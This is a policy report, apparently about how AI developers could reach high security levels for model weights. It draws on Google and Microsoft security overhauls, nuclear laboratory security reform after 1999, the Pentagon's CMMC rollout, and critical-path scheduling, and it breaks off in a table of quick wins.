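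Work that every team had to do on its own systems was further behind. In November 2025, according to Microsoft, 72 percent of services wrote their security logs in the standard format, and a project to remove excessive privileges from applications was 78 percent complete. Limits on network connections were enforced for about 500,000 cloud resources, and more than twice as many were in a learning mode, which serves much the same purpose as Google's simulator. The target date for replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break is 2029 for critical products.

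The percentages are hard to compare over time. The sign-in figure covered accounts in one report, staff and devices in the next, and staff-device pairs in the last. Microsoft fixed 73 percent of cloud vulnerabilities within its target time in April 2025 and 72 percent in November, but it had expanded the programme to cover more vulnerabilities in between, so it may have made more progress than these figures suggest. The company warned in 2024 that it would never reach 100 percent on many of its standards, because the amount of work keeps changing.

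Microsoft also set the objectives and measured its own progress. The Board had recommended that CISA check every year which security practices the large cloud companies had adopted, and publish the results. Such a check would be more useful than more precise figures from Microsoft. Even then, high adoption would show only that the controls were in place, and a year with no reported intrusions could mean either that they worked or that nobody had noticed an intruder.

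### Why some changes took weeks and others years

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Its papers on BeyondCorp date no step this short | Revoking the stolen key, fixing the flaw in email and replacing other signing keys |
| Months, up to a year and a half | Moving more than half of its computers after web applications were behind the proxy | Storing keys in hardware and automating their replacement; moving most staff to sign-in that resists phishing |
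| Years | Checking certificates across the office network, rating devices, closing exceptions | Standard logs, fewer privileges, limits on network connections |

Microsoft made its June 2023 fixes quickly because a few teams controlled the systems involved and everyone agreed it was an emergency. Changes that took months affected many more people, but each person needed roughly the same thing, such as a new way to sign in. The slowest work required hundreds of teams to change systems that differed from one another, often with help from people who had since moved to other jobs.

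More engineers can speed up the rewriting, but they can't easily speed up the search for what needs it. A program that runs only at the end of the year, to close the accounts, may not appear in a month of traffic logs, and its owners may have forgotten that it uses the old network. If the company cuts the connection anyway, it won't discover the dependency until the year-end close fails. Microsoft had already had an outage while replacing keys by hand, and it responded by no longer replacing them.

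### How far the lesson carries over to AI developers

Peck and colleagues thought that organisations of any size could use Google's methods. AI developers have some advantages. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so neither has an identity system from around 2000. They have fewer employees to move, and they can buy products that Google had to invent. Some of the controls are already in place, such as Anthropic's physical security keys. A developer with a few thousand staff could probably finish the changes that took Microsoft 17 months in well under a year.

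AI developers are at a disadvantage because everything around the weights changes so quickly. Researchers constantly write new code to train and study models, and the companies keep adding computing capacity at outside providers. An inventory that took six months to compile would be partly out of date by the time it was finished. Google and Microsoft both had to make their inventories update automatically, and an AI developer would need to do so from the start.

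AI researchers may also resist more than Google's employees did. Microsoft's engineers found that developers tend to work around security requirements that hurt their productivity. AI researchers would have a strong reason to do so at SL5, because they could no longer try out code interactively on protected weights. An AI developer would need to build good substitutes first, much as Google built its proxy before moving most of its staff.

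A developer could take the first steps before those substitutes are ready. It could log every program that reads model weights and simulate a rule that lets only approved programs read them. The simulation would block nothing, so researchers would hardly notice it, and within months the developer would have a much better estimate of how long the real change would take. The developer could also inspect the computers of any start-up it buys before connecting them to its network. Exceptions would need owners and expiry dates, as at Google, and a budget that continues after most staff have moved to the new system.

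Starting early helps most while a company is small, because each team that builds tools on direct access to the weights adds to what someone will later have to find, understand and replace.

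## Security reform at the US nuclear weapons laboratories after 1999

The US nuclear weapons laboratories had to change how thousands of scientists treated secrets while their leaders kept leaving, whereas Google and Microsoft rebuilt their systems under leaders who stayed long enough to insist on the change. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns them, but contractors run them, and the University of California had managed Los Alamos since the 1940s. In 1999 the laboratories already had the armed guards, vaults and cleared staff that an AI developer would need years to assemble, yet serious lapses continued for more than a decade after the government ordered reform.

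### Two decades of warnings

In March 1999 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the laboratories. A panel under former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in 90 days and reported in June (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999). *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) reports that the panel analysed about 115 earlier investigations and reports, dating back to 1979.

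One of these warnings proved accurate. In 1986 inspectors found that a user at one laboratory could move a classified file to the open part of the computer system without anyone noticing. In April 1999 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, confirmed that nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos had ended up on an unclassified system.

Rudman's panel put much of the blame on turnover. DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years, and officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A task force proposed changes in December 1990, and most disappeared when a new administration arrived two years later. A deputy secretary drew up another list of changes in 1996, and the department dropped it after he left.

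Authority was also split. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they answered, "It depends." Until Richardson reorganised the department in 1999, Sandia answered to nine DOE security organisations.

The laboratories were much better at guarding their perimeters than at counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies) or limiting clearances. Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed guard, but DOE spent only $2.3 million of the $3.7 million it budgeted for counterintelligence in 1997. Some employees held clearances for secure areas only to shorten their walk from the car park.

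### The directive of 1998

In October 1997 the heads of the FBI and the CIA told DOE's leaders that the department urgently needed to act. Several senior officials expected the department's staff to ignore an order from their own secretary, so they sought one from the president. Presidential Decision Directive 61 required DOE to set up an independent counterintelligence office under an FBI executive and report on its progress within 120 days.

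| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 February 1998 | Clinton signs the directive |
| 1 April 1998 | The FBI executive arrives and begins a 90-day study |
| 1 July 1998 | DOE receives the study, a day after its secretary resigns |
| 13 November 1998 | Richardson, the next secretary, sends the White House an action plan |
| 4 March 1999 | The laboratories receive the plan for carrying it out |

The directive took almost 13 months to reach the people who had to follow it. The secretary's departure explains some of the delay, but DOE officials also fought over whether the directive covered all the laboratories and how widely to use polygraphs. Some declined to help, saying "It won't work."

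By mid-June 1999 DOE reported that it had met substantially all of the directive's requirements. But Rudman's panel pointed out that an employee could still copy weapons secrets onto a tape, put it in a pocket and walk out. One laboratory, ordered to check outgoing email for leaks, was reading the messages but ignoring the attachments, so it could report compliance with a check that would hardly have hindered a spy.

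### The Cox report and the Wen Ho Lee case

In 1995 a US intelligence agency obtained a classified Chinese document that described seven American nuclear warheads. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated the losses. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's report prompted Clinton to call in Rudman.

Rudman's panel accepted that China had sensitive information but found the more dramatic claims about the damage unsupported. It also criticised investigators for looking for the source only among bomb designers at the laboratories. Key details of one warhead, the W-88, had been available to many government and military organisations since at least 1983.

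Investigators settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, as their suspect. The Attorney General's Review Team, led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, later found that DOE had misrepresented the evidence to the FBI and that the FBI had failed to check it. The team concluded that investigators had spent "years investigating the wrong crime" (quoted in FAS Project on Government Secrecy, 2001).

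Meanwhile, Lee kept his access to classified material. The FBI at first wanted DOE to leave it in place so that he wouldn't suspect anything. In August 1997 the FBI's director told DOE that the investigation was no longer a reason to do so, but DOE didn't restrict his access until December 1998. He could enter a vault with 50,000 classified documents, and in 1997 he copied some of the most valuable weapons secrets onto a tape. He had signed waivers in 1995 that allowed monitoring of his work computer, but the FBI didn't learn of them for years.

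Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* published an article about the suspected leak, according to Democracy Now!'s *Wen Ho Lee*. That December the government charged him with 59 felonies, and he spent nine months in jail. In September 2000 he accepted a plea agreement, and the government dropped every charge that carried a life sentence. The judge considered the time in jail a fair penalty for Lee's offence but apologised for the harsh conditions and said he had been misled by the executive branch.

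### The hard drives and the new agency

Rudman's panel concluded that DOE could not reform itself. It proposed moving nuclear weapons work into a new agency, either semi-autonomous within DOE or fully independent. Richardson resisted, and the American Institute of Physics reported that he had threatened to recommend a veto of the pending legislation. Congress chose the semi-autonomous design, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was established in 2000.

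That spring the laboratories had another crisis. On 1 June the director of Los Alamos learned that two hard drives containing nuclear secrets had been missing for at least 24 days. The drives belonged to a team that disables terrorists' nuclear devices. On 16 June someone found them behind a photocopier, in an area that investigators had already searched twice. Baker and Hamilton, two former members of Congress, reviewed the incident but could not establish whether anyone had stolen the drives.

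By then the laboratories had gone through Richardson's reforms, which included new controls on removable drives and a two-day halt for security training. Rudman complained that DOE had done little to follow his panel's advice, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). The NNSA could not yet have helped much. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that senators had blocked the agency's first head for months and confirmed him only in the week the drives turned up.

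Staff who knew about the loss had not reported it. Baker and Hamilton recommended abolishing DOE's "zero tolerance" policy on information security lapses so that employees could report mistakes without fearing for their careers. A missing drive is probably easiest to trace in the first few hours, so the delay in reporting may have done more harm than the original carelessness.

### Polygraphs and recruitment

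A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in breathing and pulse, while a person answers questions. The Department of Energy accepted a polygraph programme only after the national security adviser and the head of the CIA intervened, and in June 1999 it still had no effective programme.

Lee's first polygraph test illustrates one reason for scientists' doubts. The DOE contractor that tested him in December 1998 concluded that he had passed, but DOE's own polygraph manager and the FBI later rejected that conclusion.

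Because spies are rare, a screening test can flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose a laboratory tests 5,000 people, five of whom are spies, with a test that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest staff. It will flag four spies and about 500 innocent people. The laboratory must then investigate all of them, and the fifth spy will have passed. A stricter threshold for flagging people would flag fewer innocent people but miss more spies.

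It is hard to say how many scientists left or stayed away because of such measures. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported that more people were turning down jobs at Los Alamos and that many computer scientists were leaving, but private companies were offering the computer scientists better pay. Baker and Hamilton thought morale was devastated, but AIP noted that they attributed this to the Lee affair, the hard drives and a recent fire together, so nobody can isolate the effect of polygraphs.

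### The shutdown of 2004

In July 2004, two classified disks appeared to be missing from Los Alamos. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, told staff who found security trivial or inconvenient to "seek employment elsewhere", according to Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (2004). A laser accident then partially blinded a student, and on 16 July Nanos suspended all but critical work.

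GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the laboratory restarted work after the stand-down. Managers sorted 384 activities by risk. Most low-risk work resumed by mid-August, while most of the riskiest work, including the use of removable classified disks, resumed between October and February. Review teams listed more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and staff had to resolve over 400 of them before restarting the affected work.

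According to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005), the disks had never existed, although someone had recorded bar codes for them, and the FBI reached the same conclusion. The laboratory might have discovered this quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet, according to the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and the NNSA estimated that it cost at most $370 million. The NNSA counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity had restarted, which overstated the cost. GAO could not calculate the actual cost because the laboratory had not recorded the hours employees spent on the shutdown. Almost all the affected programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005.

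Los Alamos had a sensible rule that every disk be accounted for, but it failed. The lab had about 35,000 disks and other removable items, and the count depended on people filling in the forms honestly. By March 2005 staff had destroyed about 15,000 items and moved the rest into 20 vaults run by specialists. This probably improved security more than the director's warning did, because far fewer people now kept disks that they could lose.

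In 2003 DOE decided to let other organisations compete to run Los Alamos. A consortium took over in June 2006, and GAO noted that the University of California was one of its members. Later that year a contract worker took classified files home, so the new management had not solved the security problem either.

GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports that the laboratory reduced its accountable electronic items from 87,000 to 4,472 and destroyed an estimated 1.4 million old classified documents. Computers without removable storage serve the same purpose, since employees can't use them to copy data onto a tape and carry it out.

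### The break-in at Y-12

The next failure had little to do with scientists' attitudes. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached its uranium storage building. The guards did not see the activists until after they had cut the fences. Y-12 was spending about $150 million a year on security and was considered one of the country's most secure sites.

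The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that a camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. Y-12 had rated its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. It also found that another camera showed the intruders, but the officer operating it did not notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists hammered on the building, guards took them for maintenance workers.

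One contractor maintained the cameras and alarms, and another employed the guards. The guard contractor had raised many concerns about a new security system, but the maintenance contractor treated several of them as optional improvements and postponed them. Federal officials knew that repairs were piling up but said that, under the NNSA's system of contractor self-governance, they could not intervene as long as temporary measures, such as sending a guard to look, were in place.

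The NNSA nevertheless rated Y-12 highly. Its ratings drew on quarterly reports from the local federal office, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. Staff tested cameras only by checking that a picture arrived, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders at once.

After the break-in, Y-12 repaired most of the critical equipment, and the NNSA put the guards under the main contractor. As part of the improved oversight, inspectors planned to test the guards' knowledge. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that someone found a copy of the test in a patrol car the day before the test. The test and its answers had reached many of the guard company's employees. The inspector general found no evidence of intent to cheat but doubted the testimony of those involved.

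### Discipline or panic

Rudman's panel held that the laboratories had a deeply rooted disregard for security, and that reorganisation would achieve little unless attitudes changed. The later record gives this view some support. Laboratory officials told GAO that in both incidents before the 2004 shutdown, employees had ignored procedures and then tried to hide what had happened.

John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, led a commission on the laboratories that reported in 2002. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that DOE had reacted to the scandals with blanket rules, some of which applied even to laboratories that did no classified work. In his account, scientists came to believe that security staff cared more about demonstrating compliance than protecting secrets, while security staff came to distrust the scientists. Hamre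 wanted DOE to protect its few "islands" of sensitive work well instead of trying to protect everything.

John Hamre thought the reforms had made the confusion over authority worse. DOE and the new NNSA each had a counterintelligence chief, so information about possible spies went to two places. His commission's *Science and Security in the 21st Century* recommended making line managers responsible for security, as they already were for safety.

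The evidence is mixed on whether racial bias led DOE to select Lee as a suspect. The Attorney General's Review Team rejected that claim, but *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) noted that this contradicted statements by other government officials. Investigators can also do harm without intending to discriminate. They concentrated on Lee and his wife when the information could have come from several organisations, which left any other source free to continue.

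Both readings seem partly right, and the Lee case supports both. The government treated him as a likely spy while letting him use the country's most sensitive files without supervision. Neither reading explains Y-12 very well, because the main problems there were poor maintenance, divided responsibility and flattering reports.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Like the laboratories, AI developers depend on open discussion and foreign-born researchers. Harsh rules could drive people away faster than at Los Alamos, because an AI researcher can often find similar work at a competitor. If a foreign employee were suspected of spying, companies might also treat nationality as evidence and so overlook a spy who doesn't fit the pattern.

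An AI developer's task is easier in some ways. A chief executive who stays for years can give an order without passing it through field offices and congressional committees. Hamre's islands also suit model weights, but they suit research ideas less well because many people carry those ideas in their heads.

But a developer that rents computing capacity splits responsibility for security, as happened at Y-12, where one company ran the alarms and another employed the guards. A long halt may also be harder for the developer than it was for Los Alamos, which kept receiving government money during its shutdown and had no commercial rival to take its customers.

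Five years of orders, training and threats after the Rudman report did not prevent the falsified inventory of 2004. A developer that expects to need stricter security habits by 2029 should therefore begin working on them well before its secure building opens. The precise lead time is unknown because nobody measured behaviour at the laboratories consistently from year to year.

An AI developer can begin with realistic tests. By its own account, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) now regularly tests whether its defences can detect, delay and stop an intruder, and rehearses whole attacks in larger exercises. These tests directly address the weakness at Y-12. Without warning its security team, an AI developer could ask a trusted employee to try to copy a harmless file marked as model weights, and record how long it takes anyone to respond.

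## The slow rollout of security rules for US defence contractors

The Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 private companies. For years it relied on them to report whether they were protecting its information, much as the NNSA relied on its contractors' self-assessments at Y-12. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the department's attempt to check whether they are. Congress ordered a framework of this kind in 2019, but by December 2026 passing an outside check was still not a general condition for winning contracts. Most of the security measures had been compulsory since 2016, so the department spent these years working out how to verify compliance with existing requirements.

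### What contractors must protect and who checks

CMMC covers two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is unpublished material that a company receives from the government, or produces for it, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive material, such as some weapons data, that laws or government policies require people to handle with particular care.

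GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels of certification. Officials choose the level for each contract, and a company must have reached that level by the time it receives the award.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
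| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 and 24 more against persistent, skilled hackers | A government team, every three years |

At Level 2, outside assessors read a company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the measures. The government team responsible for Level 3 also inspects the assessors' firms, which must meet Level 2 themselves. Between assessments, a company must affirm every year that it still complies. CMMC doesn't cover classified information, so even Level 3 falls well short of SL5.

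### From self-attestation to suspension

The 110 requirements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government. The Pentagon put them into contracts in the 2010s but did little to check that companies met them. In 2019 its inspector general found that companies did not apply the requirements consistently. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 review that found all ten research contractors it examined in violation. The sample is small, and a company can violate the standard by missing just one of the 110 requirements, but these companies had had about five years to comply.

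| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The Pentagon requires the 110 measures |
| 2019 | Congress orders a framework for contractors' cybersecurity |
| 2020 | The Pentagon establishes the first version of CMMC |
| November 2021 | It announces a simpler version |
| October 2024 | It completes the rule that sets up the programme |
| 10 November 2025 | The contract rule takes effect, and Phase I begins with self-assessments |
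| 13 July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends Phase II and the later milestones |
| 10 November 2026 | Planned start of Phase II, with outside assessments |
| November 2027 | Planned start of Phase III, with government assessments for Level 3 |
| November 2028 | Planned start of Phase IV, covering all relevant contracts |

Phase II did not begin on time. The Pentagon suspended it in two memoranda and announced a 60-day review (Holland & Knight, 2026). It also told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from current solicitations and contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026). Companies must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government can still make spot checks.

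Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in October a task force outlined several short- and medium-term changes. The options included a narrower restart of Phase II, according to *CMMC Pause*, a 30 October post by the security company Hive Systems. At that point the Pentagon had neither approved the changes nor set a new date.

Even on the original schedule, twelve years would have passed between the requirement for the 110 measures and the last phase of checking.

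### Four causes of delay

Rule-making took up most of the time before November 2025. The Pentagon needed one rule to create the programme and another to put it into contracts. Turning the 2021 redesign into the first rule took almost three years, and bringing the second into force took another year. In March 2025 an official still had "a hope and a prayer" of starting by the middle of the year, despite a new demand that the department scrap ten existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). The contract rule came only a few months later, so deregulation explains little of the total delay.

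Meanwhile, NIST revised the 110 underlying requirements in May 2024, five months before the Pentagon completed a programme rule based on the old version. If the Pentagon adopts the new revision, the bodies that train assessors expect to need up to a year to update their courses and exams. A rule for AI developers would have this problem more often, because their computer systems change faster than those of a typical parts supplier.

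Objections to cost led to both the 2021 redesign and the 2026 suspension. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers. The department estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside Level 2 assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessors. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance as high as $594,000. Much of the difference is spending on security that companies handling sensitive information should already have had, and the assessors' fee is about 5 percent of the larger figure.

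Comments from the companies fit this reading. Hive Systems relays a Federal News Network investigation of internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments, but suspending those assessments does not reduce the other burdens.

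The Pentagon's worry about losing suppliers was reasonable. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, calling CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. A newcomer would have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it could compete for its first contract. Large contractors also demanded Level 2 from small suppliers that handled no sensitive information, in case they needed to share some later.

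The shortage of assessors had not yet delayed a deadline, but it probably would have after November 2026. By December 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead a team. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, estimates that about 80,000 companies need to be assessed. Recent public counts of companies that have passed are hard to find, so the following calculation assumes that none have.

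A certificate lasts three years, so assessors would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year. That is about 290 for each of the 92 firms, or more than one every working day. If a team of three assessors spent two weeks on each company and worked 50 weeks a year, the 633 assessors could complete about 5,300 assessments a year. At that rate, the first round would take 15 years. To keep up with the three-year cycle, the programme would need about 3,200 assessors, five times as many as it had.

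The team size and the two weeks are assumptions, and the phases would have spread out the demand. But even if the teams worked twice as fast, the first round would take more than seven years. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) also thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors.

Assessors take time to train. A lead assessor needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. Each firm must also pass a government inspection, and in December 2025 another 14 firms were waiting for theirs. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not planned for a shortage because private capacity was outside their control, and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

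The Pentagon's own staff were also unprepared. Programme officials wanted 70 percent of the relevant staff to complete each new course within a year of the programme's start. For the introductory course, that meant about 113,000 people, but 267 had finished it two months before the start.

It is harder to tell how much time companies lost by waiting for the final text. They had good reason to wait, since the Pentagon had already replaced one version of CMMC, and assessment firms had little reason to hire before they were sure of customers. However, MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which most respondents had Level 2 certification or were working towards it. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably more committed to certification than average. Companies that put off an assessment have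 so far saved the cost, so the next deadline will be less believable.

### What self-assessment is worth

With Phase II suspended, the Pentagon again depends mainly on the scores companies give themselves. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that these scores reached a record high in 2026, but that contractors doubted their accuracy. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence of better security.

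The threat of legal action gives companies some reason to be honest. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and says a company can be liable for a false certification even if nobody breaks in. But the government has to discover the falsehood first, and without outside assessments it depends largely on spot checks and informants.

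Few of those involved defend the old system as it stood. PreVeil wants small companies to keep assessing themselves, but with evidence that the government can audit and with penalties for misleading claims. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposes loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, accepts that the programme needs reform but defends outside assessment. Both the Cyber AB and PreVeil have an obvious interest in the outcome.

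### Standards for AI data centres

AI data centres are at a much earlier stage because they do not yet have a finished federal standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses to train leading models. It found that the standards remain useful for ordinary computer systems but were not written with AI training in mind.

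Conventional defences inspect the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the accelerators, in volumes that may be too large to inspect. Each server has a management controller, a separate computer that lets staff restart or update the server remotely. An intruder who takes over the management network could spread through the whole cluster. Long training runs save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model, but existing standards don't treat checkpoints as a special kind of asset. Outside classified work, the standards rarely require enough protection against signals that leak from equipment.

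A company could therefore pass an audit against these standards and still leave its weights exposed. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends keeping NIST's SP 800-53 standard and adding an "overlay" of requirements for AI clusters. This is probably the quickest option, since auditors already know SP 800-53 and would have to learn only the additions.

NIST is also building on earlier work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later NIST published a first draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identifies threats and basic remedies. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026, and more detailed guidelines are supposed to follow.

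The draft covers only the computing environment, which includes how people reach and manage the machines, run work on them and store data. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and staff to a related project. Those areas include most of the items with long lead times. Developers have to start on these items before the others, but the federal guidance for them is likely to arrive last.

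SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that earlier NIST publications have become contract requirements. The 110 measures behind CMMC became requirements this way, and their history shows how long the government can take to turn a published standard into a working system of checks.

### Late mandates and weak promises

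The White House has chosen a faster, voluntary approach for the largest companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what minimum the auditors should expect. This matters less if the auditors spend January learning how the companies work, but a company could also pick an auditor whose methods suit it.

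CMMC gives some support to the view that legal mandates come too late. Almost six years passed between the order from Congress and the first contracts under the final rule. If a law for AI developers passed in January 2027 and took as long, it would first take effect at the end of 2032, at least three years after the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready.

A mandate for AI developers could move faster because it would cover so few companies. If ten inspectors spent three months at each of the six companies, the work would take 15 person-years, which a small government office could manage. The companies can also afford to comply far more easily than a small machine shop can. Inspectors who can judge defences against a capable state would be hard to find, since the agencies and developers already compete for them.

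The contractors' record is a stronger argument against relying on promises. Their duties were in signed contracts, and they could face legal action for false claims, yet the inspector general found violations at all ten companies in the 2022 review. AI developers' own security policies are weaker commitments, because a company can rewrite its policy when a deadline becomes inconvenient. Rich developers with large security teams may do better than research contractors, but outsiders cannot easily tell without an inspection. Neuberger therefore seems right that the government should require more of AI developers, even if the requirement comes too late to make them start the slowest work on time.

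The government could shorten the wait by starting inspections before it finishes the standard. Inspectors could begin with SP 800-53, report what they find, and add requirements for AI clusters as NIST completes them, gaining experience as they go. The Pentagon, by contrast, spent five years on its rules and began the final phase-in with 92 assessment firms. A developer that wants an SL5 site by 2029 would still have to commit to land, power and a design before then, probably without federal guidance on how to secure the building.

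## Deciding what to start first

A developer that goes ahead without federal guidance has to choose among projects that compete for the same money and the same few security engineers. It needs a secure site, suitable chips, vetted staff and new ways for researchers to work, and some of these projects can't begin until others finish. Planners have handled such problems since the late 1950s with the critical path method, developed by Morgan Walker of DuPont and James Kelley of Remington Rand. US federal auditors use it to judge whether an agency's schedule is believable, following a guide from GAO (2015).

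### A worked example

The planner lists every task, estimates how long each will take, and records which other tasks have to finish first. The planner then works forward from the start date, scheduling each task to begin as soon as the tasks it depends on are done. The latest finish date is the earliest date the project can be complete, and the chain of tasks that leads to it is the critical path.

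Next, the planner works backwards from that date to find how late each task can finish without delaying the project. The difference between a task's latest and earliest finish is its slack. As GAO's *Ten Best Practices* explains, tasks on the critical path generally have the least slack. In a simple plan they have none.

The following plan is for a developer that wants to move its research to an isolated site. The durations are illustrative, although 36 months for the chips is close to how long the H100's protected mode took to get from NVIDIA's first patents to cloud rental.

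| Task | Months | What has to finish first | Earliest finish | Slack in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate and centralise the weights | 3 | – | Month 3 | 25 |
| Narrow the interfaces to the weights | 9 | Centralised weights | Month 12 | 25 |
| Design the site | 9 | – | Month 9 | 4 |
| Build the site | 18 | Site design | Month 27 | 4 |
| Fit out and accredit the site | 6 | Building | Month 33 | 4 |
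| Specify the chips' security features | 6 | – | Month 6 | 0 |
| Chips, from design to supply | 36 | Chip specification | Month 42 | 0 |
| Set up vetting | 6 | – | Month 6 | 19 |
| Vet the staff | 12 | Vetting set-up | Month 18 | 19 |
| Move research onto the isolated network | 9 | Interfaces, site and staff | Month 42 | 4 |
| Install the chips | 4 | Chips and site | Month 46 | 0 |

The chips determine the finish date. They take 6 months to specify, 36 to design and supply, and 4 to install, a total of 46 months. The site is ready in month 33, and the research move that follows ends in month 42, which leaves four months of slack before the deadline. Tasks in the same chain share that slack, so if the site's designers use all four months, the builders have none left.

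Suppose an executive offers to pay for faster construction or to buy chips that are already on the market.

| Plan | Site ready | Research moved | Chips installed | Everything finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Month 33 | Month 42 | Month 46 | Month 46 |
| Building finished 9 months sooner | Month 24 | Month 33 | Month 46 | Month 46 |
| Current chips, procured in 12 months instead of 36 | Month 33 | Month 42 | Month 37 | Month 42 |
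| Both changes | Month 24 | Month 33 | Month 28 | Month 33 |

The faster building saves no time by itself, because the company still has to wait for the chips. Using current chips gets them two years sooner but saves only four months overall, because the site and the research move then become the critical path. The two changes together save 13 months. A manager who assessed each proposal separately would reject the faster building, although it saves nine months if the company uses current chips.

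Current chips also give weaker protection, especially against an attacker who can tamper with the server. But the company could order current chips and specify better ones at the same time. With the faster building, it could work at the isolated site from month 33 and replace the chips when the new ones arrived. It would pay for two sets, but it might well want newer chips by then anyway.

Four months of slack is very little for a construction project. If the company argued over the site's design for an extra year, the site would be ready in month 45 and the research move would finish in month 54. The planners of the uranium store at Y-12 spent about five years on design and redesign. A manager who watched only the chips would notice a delay at the site too late, and GAO's *Critical Path Management* suggests also monitoring tasks that are nearly critical.

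The calculation is also optimistic because it gives each task a single duration. If the chips and the site each have an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that both are ready on time is 64 percent. GAO recommends simulating a schedule many times with uncertain durations to find out how much reserve time it needs.

### Why quick wins should not wait

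In the example, it would be foolish for the company to leave its weights scattered across its network for more than two years, even though it could do so and still finish in month 46. The critical path method minimises the finish date but doesn't account for the risk the company faces until then. Quick wins reduce that risk from the month they start working.

Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights in any given month, and narrowing the interfaces halves that chance. If the company finishes the interfaces in month 12, the chance of a theft by month 46 is about 44 percent. If it uses all 25 months of slack and finishes them in month 37, the chance is about 57 percent. Both plans finish on the same date, and the new site cannot recover weights that thieves have already copied.

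RAND's lower security levels include many useful measures that are quick to put in place. SL1 includes multifactor sign-in, regular software updates and limiting each employee's access to what the job requires. Some measures at SL2 and SL3 can also start quickly, and slower projects build on them.

| Quick win | RAND's level | Later work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems | SL2 | Narrow interfaces, caps on outgoing data, isolated storage |
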